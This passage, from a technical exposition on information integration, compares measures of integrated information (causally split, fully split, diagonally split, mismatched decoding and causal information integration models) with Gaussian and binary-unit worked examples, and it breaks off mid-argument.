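Amari and colleagues wanted to remove the arrows between different units "without destroying other constituents". The causally split model therefore keeps the correlations among past states, the correlations among present states, and each unit's influence on itself. Each $y_i$ may depend on $x_i$ in any way, so a unit may keep its value, reverse it or take a new value independent of it. The model keeps the correlations among present states because outside noise may affect several units at once, making them change together without any of them acting on another.

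The model allows more than correlated noise, however, because its constraints deal with each present unit separately. In the best split version of the swap, neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ alone depends on the past, but whether they differ does. Boege discusses the rule that would exclude this, the Composition property: if a variable is independent of $B$ and independent of $C$, then it is independent of the pair $(B,C)$. The rule fails for many distributions, even when every combination has positive probability. For example, adding a little noise to the split version of the swap makes every combination possible, but the pair $(y_1,y_2)$ still depends on the past. Independence statements about several present units therefore need not combine, although statements about several past units do under mild conditions.

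### The Gaussian case: a diagonal matrix

The constraint is easiest to picture in a linear system with Gaussian noise,

$$Y = AX + E,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are now lists of real numbers, such as voltages. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of $x_j$ in producing $y_i$, and $E$ is noise that is independent from one step to the next. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma(E)$ has the noise variance of each unit on the diagonal, and off the diagonal it records how far the noise in one unit goes together with the noise in another.

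Given the past, $y_i$ has a normal distribution with mean $\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$ and a variance that does not depend on $x$. So $y_i$ is independent of the other units' pasts, given its own, exactly when $A_{ij} = 0$ for every $j \ne i$. This assumes that no past state is an exact linear combination of the others. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ were always equal, weight could move from one to the other without changing the mean of $y_i$. A split version is therefore a system $Y = A'X + E'$ with $A'$ diagonal and $\Sigma(E')$ free.

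The projection does not simply erase the off-diagonal entries of $A$, since the minimization also readjusts the diagonal ones. Oizumi and colleagues show that the best split version satisfies

$$\Sigma(E') = \Sigma(E) + (A-A')\,\Sigma(X)\,(A-A')^{T},$$

where $\Sigma(X)$ is the covariance of the past states. Whatever influence $A'$ can no longer carry turns into additional noise. The measure compares the size of the noise before and after:

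$$\Phi_{CIS} = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{|\Sigma(E')|}{|\Sigma(E)|}.$$

The vertical bars denote the determinant, which summarizes the prediction error of the whole system in a single number. Suppose unit 2 is fresh noise with variance 1 at each step, and unit 1 takes unit 2's last value plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The error variance in predicting $y_1$ is 1 if $x_2$ is known and 2 if it isn't. The split model can't get this error variance below 2, so $\Phi_{CIS} = \tfrac12\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits.

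Granger causality, a standard tool for time series, uses this comparison of prediction errors. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the remaining information allows. For Gaussian variables, transfer entropy is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. Oizumi and colleagues point out that $\Phi_{CIS}$ agrees with the multivariate version of Granger causality that uses the determinant.

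### Prediction without influence, and influence without prediction

Amari and colleagues repeat the caution that these influences need not be actual causation, but of the measures they compare, they still consider $\Phi_{CIS}$ the closest to the original philosophy of integrated information theory.

The swap, in which each unit always takes the other's last value, shows how far the statistics can depart from the mechanism. Suppose each past value is 0 or 1 equally often, and the two agree with probability $c$. The transfer entropy from unit 2 to unit 1 is the uncertainty about $x_2$ that remains when we know $x_1$, which is $-c\log_2 c - (1-c)\log_2(1-c)$. The swap's divergence from a split model that keeps both values with probability $c$ and reverses both with probability $1-c$ is the same. $\Phi_{CIS}$ is at least as large as any transfer entropy between the units and no larger than the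 divergence from any split model, so it also has this value.

| Probability $c$ that the two past values agree | $\Phi_{CIS}$ of the swap (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (independent) | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.81 |
| 9/10 | 0.47 |
| 99/100 | 0.08 |
| 1 (always equal) | 0 |

The wiring is the same in every row. In the last row, the system has the same statistics as two unconnected units that each keep their own value, so no function of $p(x,y)$ can distinguish the two systems. An undisturbed swap always matches some pair of unconnected units in this way. If it starts in 00 or 11, it stays there. If it starts in 01, it alternates between 01 and 10, as would two unconnected units that each reverse their own value at every step. $\Phi_{CIS}$ is therefore 0 for any single undisturbed run. It is 1 bit only when someone, or noise, puts the system in different states and the data include all of them.

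Conditioning on more of the past would not help. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) discusses the same mutual copying, an example from an earlier paper, for transfer entropy that conditions on the receiver's entire past. Each unit's value two steps ago already determines its next value, so the other unit's past adds no information and the transfer entropy is zero, "although both variables heavily influence one another".

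The constraint can also be violated when neither unit influences the other. Suppose an outside signal, a fresh coin flip at each step, reaches unit 2 at once and unit 1 one step later. Then $y_1$ always equals $x_2$, the transfer entropy from unit 2 to unit 1 is 1 bit, and $\Phi_{CIS}$ is 1 bit. The joint distribution is the same as if unit 1 were copying unit 2, but the units are not connected, and forcing unit 2 to a different value would not affect unit 1.

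### What an intervention adds

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a calculus that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. In his notation, $p(y|x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among cases in which $X$ is $x$, and $p(y|\mathrm{do}(x))$ is its distribution when someone sets $X$ to $x$. For unit 1 and the delayed signal, $y_1$ is certain to be 1 if we observe $x_2 = 1$, but it is equally likely to take either value if we set $x_2$ to 1.

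Janzing and colleagues apply this to arrows and distinguish ignoring an arrow from cutting it. Ignoring the arrow from $x_2$ to $y_1$ means predicting $y_1$ from $x_1$ alone, using the correlations in the data. The divergence is then the conditional mutual information, which for one time step is the transfer entropy. Cutting the arrow means feeding $y_1$ an independent random copy of $x_2$ that has the same overall frequencies. Their example is a vaccine that works less well in old people, who also ask for it more often. Ignoring the arrow from vaccination to infection means predicting infection from age alone, in a population where people still choose whether to get vaccinated. Cutting it means handing out the same number of doses at random.

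They prove that, for an effect with two causes, cutting costs at least as much as ignoring:

$$\text{strength of } x_2 \to y_1 \;=\; I(X_2;Y_1|X_1) + D_{KL}\big(p(y_1|x_1)\,\|\,p_{\text{cut}}(y_1|x_1)\big).$$

The two quantities are equal when the causes are independent, and the gap between them widens as the causes become more alike. In the swap, the extra term exactly offsets the drop in transfer entropy, so each arrow has a strength of 1 bit for every value of $c$. Calculating this strength requires knowing how $y_1$ would respond to past states that the data may not contain. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, the state 01 never occurs, so the response to it is never observed. Janzing and colleagues assume that this response is available, and acknowledge that it cannot be learned from observation even if the arrows are known. They also assume that no hidden variable affects more than one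 of the observed ones.

Even when we can intervene on an input, we have to take account of the other inputs to measure its influence, as the single-arrow condition does. If we set one input of an XOR gate while the other remains a fair coin, the output is a fair coin whichever value we set. The input's average effect is therefore zero, even though the output depends on it.

Integrated information theory's measures use interventions. In version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues write the transition probabilities as $p(y|\mathrm{do}(x))$ and hold the units outside the system fixed in their current state. They also assume that the units' present states are independent given the past, so the equal-time correlations that $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ permits cannot arise in their systems. *PyPhi* (2017), which documents the software for these calculations, defines cutting a connection in much the same way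 as Janzing and colleagues, except that the target receives uniformly random states instead of states with the observed frequencies.

$\Phi_{CIS}$ can also be used with interventions. If an experimenter sets the past states at random, covering all combinations, then $p(y|x)$ and $p(y|\mathrm{do}(x))$ coincide, and a violation of $p(y_i|x) = p(y_i|x_i)$ means that changing some other unit changes $y_i$. $\Phi_{CIS}$ is then 1 bit for the swap and 0 for the delayed outside signal. Setting the past states this way is feasible in a simulation but rarely in a brain.

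*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) distinguishes causal effect, which requires intervention, from information transfer, a conditional correlation that transfer entropy measures. $\Phi_{CIS}$ computed from observational data falls under information transfer. The paper recommends interventional measures for establishing causal relationships where possible, but describes them as too microscopic for studying how a system computes. It counts transfer entropy as information transfer only if the source is already known to be a cause of the target. By that standard, a researcher who computes $\Phi_{CIS}$ from a recording needs separate evidence of the causal connections before calling the result a measure of influence.

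## How do other split models differ from the causally split one?

The causally split model removes the dependence of each unit's present on the other units' pasts and leaves everything else free. Other split models remove more than this, or something slightly different. The choice of split model can change Φ by one bit, even in a system of two binary units.

### The fully split model

In the **fully split model**, each unit's present depends only on its own past, and the units also take their new values independently of one another:

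$$\mathcal{M}_{FS} = \Big\{\, q : q(y|x) = \prod_i q(y_i|x_i) \Big\}.$$

This is the model that Ay introduced in 2001, and the divergence from it is called **stochastic interaction**, $\Phi_{SI}$. It has a closed form. Set $q(x) = p(x)$, as before. The divergence is then

$$-H(Y|X) - \sum_i \sum_{x_i,y_i} p(x_i,y_i)\log_2 q(y_i|x_i),$$

and each term of the outer sum is smallest when $q(y_i|x_i) = p(y_i|x_i)$. So

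$$\Phi_{SI} = \sum_i H(Y_i|X_i) - H(Y|X).$$

Barrett and Seth arrived at the same quantity from integrated information theory, as Mediano and colleagues explain. Averaged over states, Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 measure can be written in two ways: as the mutual information of the whole minus that of the parts, or as the conditional entropies of the parts minus that of the whole. The two forms are equal only if all past states are equally likely. With the observed distribution of past states, the first form becomes the measure that can go negative, and the second becomes stochastic interaction, which cannot. Stochastic interaction is larger by the information that the parts share at a single moment. For the two copying units that always agree, this is 1 bit, so the first form gives $-1$ and stochastic interaction is 0.

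For two units, adding and subtracting $H(Y_1|X)$ and $H(Y_2|X)$ shows what $\Phi_{SI}$ contains:

$$\Phi_{SI} = I(Y_1;X_2|X_1) + I(Y_2;X_1|X_2) + I(Y_1;Y_2|X).$$

The first two terms are the transfer entropies between the units. The last is the dependence between the present values that remains after conditioning on the past, which the causally split model does not constrain.

*Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* isolates this last term with a two-unit example. The units have no connections to each other or to themselves, and they receive Gaussian noise with correlation $c$ at each step. The present is independent of the past, so $I(X;Y) = 0$. But $\Phi_{SI}$ is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-c^2)$, which is 1.2 bits at $c = 0.9$ and grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1.

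### The diagonally split model

Amari's remedy was to allow a link between the present values, so that correlated noise costs nothing. The **diagonally split model** is

$$\mathcal{M}_{DS} = \Big\{\, q : q(x,y) = f(x)\,g(y)\prod_i h_i(x_i,y_i) \Big\},$$

where $f$, $g$ and the $h_i$ can be any non-negative functions that make the probabilities add up to 1. The function $f$ covers dependence among the past values and $g$ covers dependence among the present ones, while $h_i$ connects a unit's past to its own present. No factor contains $x_i$ together with $y_j$ for a different unit $j$. In a diagram with the past states in one column and the present states in the next, these missing links are the diagonals.

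The links in this model have no direction, and this changes the independence conditions. Amari and colleagues give them for two units:

$$Y_1 \perp X_2 \mid (X_1, Y_2) \quad\text{and}\quad Y_2 \perp X_1 \mid (X_2, Y_1).$$

The causally split model requires $Y_1 \perp X_2 \mid X_1$. The difference is that the diagonal version also conditions on the other unit's present.

The projection onto $\mathcal{M}_{DS}$ is the member $q^*$ that agrees with $p$ about the distribution of $x$, the distribution of $y$ and the distribution of each pair $(x_i,y_i)$. To see why, compare $q^*$ with any other member $q$. The logarithm of $q^*/q$ is a sum of terms that depend on $x$ alone, on $y$ alone or on a single pair $(x_i,y_i)$, so its average is the same under $p$ as under $q^*$. This gives

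$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q^*) = D_{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q) \ge 0.$$

The resulting measure, $\Phi_{DS}$, has no closed form in general, because finding the distribution with these properties takes an iterative calculation.

Amari and colleagues found a problem with $\Phi_{DS}$ in the linear Gaussian system $Y = AX + E$. The causally split model requires $A$ to be diagonal, but the diagonally split model requires $\Sigma(E)^{-1}A$ to be diagonal. The two requirements coincide when the noise in different units is uncorrelated, but not otherwise. Suppose that each unit's noise has variance 1, that the noise correlation is 0.8, and that

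$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $A$ is half of $\Sigma(E)$, so $\Sigma(E)^{-1}A$ is diagonal and $\Phi_{DS} = 0$. Yet each unit's present value includes 0.4 times the other's past value. If the past values are independent with variance 1, each transfer entropy is $\tfrac12\log_2 1.16 = 0.11$ bits, and $\Phi_{CIS}$ is at least that large. Amari and colleagues concluded that $\Phi_{DS}$ does not purely measure causal influence.

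### Mismatched decoding

*Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* starts from a different question: how much can someone learn about the past state of a system from its present state? With the true probabilities $p(y|x)$, the answer is $I(X;Y)$. Now suppose the person decodes with the false model $\prod_i p(y_i|x_i)$, which treats the parts as independent. This **mismatched decoding** recovers a smaller amount, $I^*$, and the measure is the shortfall:

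$$\Phi_{MD} = I(X;Y) - I^*.$$

The paper writes the measure as $\Phi^*$. Amari and colleagues renamed it $\Phi_{MD}$. The amount recovered is

$$I^* = \max_\beta \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 \frac{\prod_i p(y_i|x_i)^\beta}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\prod_i p(y_i|x'_i)^\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how much weight the decoder gives to the false model. Values above 1 sharpen the model's probabilities, and values below 1 flatten them. At $\beta = 0$ the decoder gets no information from the present state, so $I^*$ is never negative and $\Phi_{MD}$ never exceeds $I(X;Y)$.

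$\Phi_{MD}$ is also the smallest divergence from $p$ to a distribution of the form

$$q_\beta(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y)\,\frac{\prod_i p(y_i|x_i)^\beta}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\prod_i p(y_i|x'_i)^\beta}.$$

These distributions make up the mismatched decoding model, $\mathcal{M}_{MD}$, a single curve that passes through $p(x)\,p(y)$ at $\beta = 0$. The curve depends on $p$, so each system has its own split model. $\Phi_{MD}$ is attractive because it is close to the theory's 2008 version, and equals Balduzzi and Tononi's measure averaged over states if all past states are equally likely.

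### Which models contain which

The fully split model lies inside both the diagonally split and the causally split model. Setting $f(x) = q(x)$, $h_i = q(y_i|x_i)$ and $g = 1$ in the diagonal formula gives a fully split distribution. The decoding curve also lies inside the diagonally split model, since $q_\beta$ is a product of a function of $x$, a function of $y$ and the factors $p(y_i|x_i)^\beta$. The set $\mathcal{M}_I$, in which present and past are independent, lies inside the diagonally split and causally split models but not inside the fully split one, which does not allow correlated noise. Neither the diagonally split model nor the causally split model contains the other.

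The rule for nested models gives most of the inequalities between the measures. A short calculation supplies one more. At $\beta = 1$, the divergence from $p$ to $q_\beta$ is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_1) = \Phi_{SI} - D_{KL}\big(p(y)\,\|\,r(y)\big),$$

where $r(y) = \sum_x p(x)\prod_i p(y_i|x_i)$ is the distribution of present states that the fully split version would produce. So $\Phi_{MD}$ is never larger than $\Phi_{SI}$, a pattern that Tegmark had noticed in 3,000 randomly generated systems. Altogether,

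$$\Phi_{DS} \le \Phi_{MD} \le \Phi_{SI}, \qquad \Phi_{MD} \le I(X;Y),$$

$$\Phi_{CIS} \le \Phi_{SI}, \qquad \Phi_{CIS} \le I(X;Y).$$

$\Phi_{CIS}$ can be larger or smaller than $\Phi_{DS}$ and $\Phi_{MD}$. In the Gaussian example above, $\Phi_{DS}$ is 0 and $\Phi_{MD}$ is less than 0.03 bits, both below $\Phi_{CIS}$. In several of the systems below, they are larger than $\Phi_{CIS}$.

The models also differ in curvature. $\mathcal{M}_I$, the fully split model and the diagonally split model are flat in log-probability coordinates, so the projection onto each is unique and obeys the Pythagorean relation. The causally split model is curved because its constraints concern $q(y_i|x)$, which is a sum over the present values of the other units, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. The decoding model is also curved, because its denominator changes with $\beta$, but finding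 the best point on it requires adjusting only one number.

For two binary units, the fully split model has 7 dimensions and the diagonally split model 8, against 11 for the causally split model.

### Five small systems

The following table gives the values in bits for two binary units whose past values are independent fair coins.

| System | $I(X;Y)$ | $\Phi_{SI}$ | $\Phi_{DS}$ | $\Phi_{MD}$ | $\Phi_{CIS}$ |
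|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies itself | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The units swap values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both units take the value $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both units take the value of one outside coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each unit takes its own past value XOR one shared coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

**Mutual information.** From top to bottom, $H(Y) - H(Y|X)$ is $2-0$, $2-0$, $1-0$, $1-1$ and $2-1$.

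**Stochastic interaction.** The self-copying system belongs to the fully split model, so $\Phi_{SI} = 0$. In the other four systems, each unit's present value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given that unit's own past, so $H(Y_1|X_1) + H(Y_2|X_2) = 2$. $\Phi_{SI}$ is this sum minus $H(Y|X)$. Since $H(Y|X)$ is 0 for the swap and XOR and 1 for the two systems with a coin, $\Phi_{SI}$ is 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

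For the self-copying system, the diagonally split and decoding measures are both 0 because neither can exceed $\Phi_{SI}$, which is 0. In the other four systems, each unit's present is independent of its own past, so $p(x)\,p(y)$ has the same marginals as $p$ on $x$, on $y$ and on every pair $(x_i,y_i)$. This makes it the projection of $p$ onto the diagonally split model. The decoding curve also reduces to this single point because $p(y_i|x_i)$ does not vary with $x_i$. Both measures therefore equal $I(X;Y)$.

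The self-copying system and the last system have $\Phi_{CIS} = 0$ because they satisfy the constraints of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$. The outside coin also has $\Phi_{CIS} = 0$ because $I(X;Y) = 0$. The values for XOR and the swap come from the earlier worked examples.

In the XOR system and the system with one outside coin, the present values always agree although the past values were independent. These rows describe a single step after someone has set the past at random, so stochastic interaction depends on the direction of time. Barrett and Seth defined it using the entropy of the past given the present, which would give 1 and 0 in these two rows instead of 2 and 1. Tegmark points out that the two versions agree when the statistics do not change over time.

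### Shared noise

$\Phi_{SI}$ is 1 bit for two units that only follow an outside coin. This does not depend on the direction of time. If the units follow a fresh coin at every step, so that their past values always agree too, both versions of $\Phi_{SI}$ are 1 bit and $\Phi_{MD}$ is still 0. Tegmark calls this result "arguably undesirable" but presents a case for each side. The coin arguably shouldn't count as integration because no information flows between the units, but the information flowing into both does link them. The first argument is stronger for a measure of cross-influence, because cutting any connection between the units would not change how they behave.

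The last system in the table shows a less obvious fault in $\Phi_{DS}$. Neither unit acts on the other, and if we know $x_1$, also knowing $x_2$ does not help predict $y_1$. It does help once we know $y_2$, because $x_2$ and $y_2$ together determine the coin, and the coin and $x_1$ determine $y_1$. The diagonally split model conditions on $y_2$, so $\Phi_{DS}$ counts this dependence as an influence of unit 2 on unit 1 and equals 1 bit.

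$\Phi_{MD}$ is 1 bit for a similar reason. A decoder that considers each unit alone learns nothing about the past, because the coin hides it. A decoder that considers both learns whether the past values differed, since they differed exactly when the present values differ. This shortfall comes from the coin the units share, not from any influence between them. The system is also the nearest causally split version of the swap, so $\Phi_{CIS}$ is only 1 bit for the swap, while the other measures are 2 bits.

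### Tegmark's classification

Tegmark's taxonomy places some of these measures in a larger family. He divides the system into two parts, approximates its transition probabilities by a product of separate transition probabilities for each part, and measures how bad the approximation is. Each measure depends on four choices: how to find the product (five options), which variables to compare (four), what to treat as known about the current state (three) and how to measure the difference between distributions (seven). Most of the 420 combinations are zero, undefined or equivalent to others, and with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance he lists only 21 formulas. His shortlist of seven attractive measures includes $\Phi_{SI}$ and $\Phi_{MD}$, which differ only in the distance they use. It also includes the measure from version 3.0 of the theory, although that measure is hard to compute.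 $\Phi_{DS}$ and $\Phi_{CIS}$ fall outside the scheme because the parts can share noise in their split models, whereas every option in the scheme starts from a product of separate transition probabilities.

### Is mutual information an upper limit?

Oizumi and Amari reject $\Phi_{SI}$ as a measure of integrated information because it can exceed the mutual information $I(X;Y)$. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* derives this upper limit from the original definition of integrated information as the information the whole generates beyond its parts. The parts cannot generate a negative amount, so integrated information cannot exceed the amount the whole generates. Balduzzi and Tononi's measure stays within this limit. In recordings from an awake monkey, $\Phi_{SI}$ exceeded it, staying large at time lags where the mutual information was close to zero.

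Kanwal, Grochow and Ay (2017), in *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines*, questioned the limit itself. A Boltzmann machine is a network of two-valued units in which each unit's next value depends, with some randomness, on a weighted sum of all the units' last values. The units draw their randomness separately, so no outside influence acts on several of them at once. The term for same-time dependence is then zero, and $\Phi_{SI}$ is just the sum, over all units, of the information that the other units' pasts add to a unit's own past:

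$$\Phi_{SI} = \sum_i I(Y_i;\tilde{X}_i|X_i).$$

In five-unit networks with random weights of either sign, $\Phi_{SI}$ often exceeded $I(X;Y)$. The networks were in a stationary state, so the excess did not depend on a specially chosen past. The units shared no noise, so all of $\Phi_{SI}$ came from cross-influences, and $I(X;Y)$ therefore could not be the total of the causal influences.

Kanwal and colleagues trace the problem to the link that $\mathcal{M}_I$ allows between present values. The link is there to represent outside influences, but when there are none, the projection can still use it to reproduce correlations that the units' own connections created. In the XOR system, for example, the two present values agree because both units compute the same function of the same inputs. The nearest member of $\mathcal{M}_I$ keeps this agreement by giving both units the same random value, so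 each actual transition is half as likely as in the real system and the divergence is 1 bit. If the split model allows no common source, the two values become independent coin flips, each actual transition has probability 1/4, and the divergence is 2 bits. The same objection applies to $\Phi_{DS}$ and $\Phi_{CIS}$, whose split models also permit a common source.

Kanwal and colleagues saw that no measure can both equal $\Phi_{SI}$ whenever there is no outside influence and never exceed $I(X;Y)$. For the XOR system, such a measure would have to be 2 bits and also at most 1 bit.

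The disagreement is about whether Φ should measure the total strength of the causal influences or the information lost when we cut the connections. In the XOR system, the strengths of the two influences add up to 2 bits, but cutting the connections loses only 1 bit of information. The upper limit on Φ applies only if Φ measures information loss. Oizumi and colleagues rely on both interpretations, because they describe $I(X;Y)$ as the total degree of causal interaction between past and present. Kanwal and colleagues' networks are counterexamples to that description, but not to the limit on information loss.

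Langer and Ay accept the objection but keep the limit, because they want Φ to be zero whenever the present is independent of the past. They replace the inequality $\Phi \le I(X;Y)$ with the requirement that the split model contain $\mathcal{M}_I$, which does not treat $I(X;Y)$ as a total of causal influences. They call this requirement stronger than the inequality, but for a fixed split model it admits practically the same measures, since an inequality that holds for every system already makes Φ zero whenever $I(X;Y)$ is zero. Their contribution is therefore a better justification for the limit.

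For Langer and Ay, the choice of measure depends on what the researcher knows about the system's surroundings. If nothing outside acts on several units at once, $\Phi_{SI}$ measures only the cross-influences, and a measure whose split model allows for an outside source will understate them. If such a source may exist but nobody has observed it, they consider the limit reasonable, and their own measure, $\Phi_{CII}$, explicitly includes the unknown source in the split model. The programmer of a simulated network can check which case applies. The monkey's electrodes covered only the left hemisphere, so other brain regions could have acted on several recording sites at once, and a large $\Phi_{SI}$ there could come from those regions, from influence among the recorded sites, or from both.

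## Can a system without cross-influences always be drawn as a causal graph?

Langer and Ay argue that a measure of causal influence needs a split model that corresponds to a causal graph. They object that $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$, the split model behind $\Phi_{CIS}$, does not correspond to one, so some of its members may still contain the cross-influences that the split should remove. They are right, although the example they computed does not support the objection.

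### Drawing the split models

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. To turn the graph into a statistical model, each variable is given a probability distribution that depends only on the variables with arrows into it. For two units that do not influence each other, one arrow runs from $x_1$ to $y_1$ and another from $x_2$ to $y_2$. An undirected line between $x_1$ and $x_2$ represents any correlation between the past values. Statisticians call a graph that combines arrows and lines a **chain graph**. This one represents the fully split model, $q(y|x) = q(y_1|x_1)\,q(y_2|x_2)$.

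The causally split model also lets the present values depend on each other, so its graph would need a link between $y_1$ and $y_2$. With an arrow from $y_1$ to $y_2$, $x_1$ could affect $y_2$ through $y_1$, and with an arrow from $y_2$ to $y_1$, $x_2$ could affect $y_1$ through $y_2$. The model rules out both of these influences. An undirected line gives the diagonally split model instead, whose constraints condition on the other unit's present. Chain graphs have only these two kinds of link, so none of them represents the causally split model.

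With a graph, we can see which connections the split has removed. Without one, as Langer (2024) points out in *Information Integration in Embodied Systems*, we know that the projection onto $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ keeps the actual distribution of the past, but we know only the constraints on how its present arises from that past.

### Adding the outside influence

Reichenbach's principle holds that if two variables are correlated, either one causes the other or a common cause acts on both. Wood and Spekkens (2012) place this principle at the root of causal modelling in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*. Under this principle, if units with no links between them still change together, something outside must be acting on them.

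Langer and Ay put this outside influence into the graph. They add a variable $W$, independent of the past, with an arrow to every present state. Leaving $W$ out of the result again gives the split model

$$\mathcal{M}_{CII} = \Big\{\, q : q(x,y) = q(x)\sum_w q(w)\prod_i q(y_i|x_i,w) \Big\},$$

together with the limits of such distributions. The divergence from this model is **causal information integration**, $\Phi_{CII}$. Since nobody observes $W$, the minimum runs over every possible source and every way in which the units could respond to it.

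Langer and Ay let the number of values of $W$ grow without limit, but for binary units a finite number is enough. Given its own past value, a binary unit can follow one of four fixed rules: keep the value, reverse it, always take 0 or always take 1. If a unit responds at random, we can use $W$ to choose its rule at random in advance. Two units have $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations of rules, and $n$ units have $4^n$. $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ therefore consists of all mixtures of these combinations, with any distribution of the past, and $W$ requires at most one value per combination.

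The model $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ contains every system whose present is independent of its past, because $W$ can contain the complete next state and each unit can copy its own value from $W$. So $\mathcal{M}_I \subset \mathcal{M}_{CII}$, and $\Phi_{CII}$ never exceeds the mutual information $I(X;Y)$.

### When the source is known

The programmer of a simulation may be able to record $W$, so there is no need to guess it. For this case Langer and Ay define a "ground truth" measure, $\Phi_T$. They assume that $W$ accounts for all the dependence between present states that the past leaves unexplained:

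$$p(x,y,w) = p(x)\,p(w)\prod_i p(y_i|x,w).$$

The split version replaces each $p(y_i|x,w)$ with some $q(y_i|x_i,w)$. The divergence separates into one term for $x$, one for $w$ and one for each unit. Copying $p(x)$, $p(w)$ and $p(y_i|x_i,w)$ from the actual system makes every term as small as possible, and what remains is

$$\Phi_T = \sum_i I(Y_i;\tilde{X}_i\,|\,X_i,W).$$

Each term is the information that the other units' pasts add about unit $i$ when we know its own past and the source. If there is no outside influence, $\Phi_T$ equals stochastic interaction, $\Phi_{SI}$.

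Because $W$ is independent of the past, each term splits in two:

$$I(Y_i;\tilde{X}_i|X_i,W) = I(Y_i;\tilde{X}_i|X_i) + I(W;\tilde{X}_i|X_i,Y_i).$$

The first part is zero exactly when unit $i$ satisfies the constraint of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$. The second part covers influences that $W$ masks. Suppose unit 2 takes the value $x_1$ XOR $W$, where $x_1$ and $W$ are independent fair coins. Unit 2's value alone carries no information about $x_1$, so the first part is 0. Together with $W$, it determines $x_1$ completely, so the second part is 1 bit.

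The table compares the measures, in bits, for two binary units whose past values are independent fair coin flips. The first five systems were also used to compare the other split models.

| System | $\Phi_{CIS}$ | $\Phi_{CII}$ | $\Phi_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The units swap values | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both units take the value $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both units take the value of one outside coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
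| Each unit takes its own past value XOR one shared coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 copies itself, unit 2 takes $x_1$ XOR an outside coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike $\Phi_{SI}$, $\Phi_T$ accounts for the shared coin, so it is correctly 0 for the two systems that have one. For the swap and XOR, $\Phi_T$ is 2 bits, the sum of two 1-bit influences. $\Phi_{CII}$ is only 1 bit because an imagined coin can reproduce part of the units' influence on each other.

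### The order of the three measures

In every row of the table,

$$\Phi_{CIS} \le \Phi_{CII} \le \Phi_T,$$

and this holds in general. For the first inequality, take any member of $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ and add up the probabilities over the present values of all units except $i$. This leaves

$$q(y_i|x) = \sum_w q(w)\,q(y_i|x_i,w),$$

which depends on no past state except $x_i$. So the member satisfies the constraints of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$. Since $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ lies inside $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$, its divergence cannot be the smaller one.

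For the second inequality, let $q(x,y,w)$ be the split distribution that gives $\Phi_T$. The divergence from $p$ to $q$ separates into

$$\Phi_T = D_{KL}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,q(x,y)\big) + \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,D_{KL}\big(p(w|x,y)\,\|\,q(w|x,y)\big).$$

The last sum is never negative, so the first divergence is at most $\Phi_T$. The distribution $q(x,y)$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$, so $\Phi_{CII}$ is at most the first divergence.

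Langer's further claim that $\Phi_{CII}$ and $\Phi_T$ are equal only when both are zero is mistaken. Let unit 1 copy $x_2$, let unit 2 take the value of its own fresh coin flip, and let nothing outside act on both. The transfer entropy from unit 2 to unit 1 is 1 bit, so $\Phi_{CIS}$ is at least 1 bit. $\Phi_T$ is exactly 1 bit, so all three measures are equal. The last sum in the formula above is zero whenever $p(w|x,y) = q(w|x,y)$, even if $p(x,y) \neq q(x,y)$.

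### A theorem and a conjecture

Could a more elaborate hidden structure account for the rest of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$? Langer and Ay prove that none can, as long as the whole drawing remains a chain graph. They go through the places where we could attach hidden variables to the graph of the fully split model:

- A hidden chain from $x_i$ to $y_j$ is a cross-influence with extra steps.
- A hidden source that acts on both $x_i$ and $y_j$ makes the two dependent in a way the constraints forbid.
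- Hidden variables that only receive influences from the observed ones make no difference once we ignore them.
- A source that acts only on past states changes $q(x)$, which was already free.

What remains is a source that acts on the present states, and $W$ already covers that.

The theorem would not matter if $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ and $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ were the same set. Langer and Ay conjecture that they are not, and that some members of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ cannot even be approximated by members of $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$. Their main evidence is a family of two-unit systems in which $y_2$ is random and $y_1$ depends on $x_1$ and on $y_2$:

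$$p(x,y) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\,p(y_2)\,p(y_1|x_1,y_2).$$

These systems satisfy both constraints of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$. Langer and Ay drew 500 of them at random and searched for the nearest distribution with a hidden source $W$, starting each search from 50 random points and letting $W$ take between 2 and 300 values. The average divergence was about 0.15 however many values $W$ had, and the smallest was 0.012. They concluded that the influence of $y_2$ on $y_1$ cannot come purely from outside.

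But it can. Let $W$ take the values 0 and 1 with the same probabilities as $y_2$, let unit 2 take the value of $W$, and let unit 1 respond to $x_1$ and $W$ exactly as it responded to $x_1$ and $y_2$. Then

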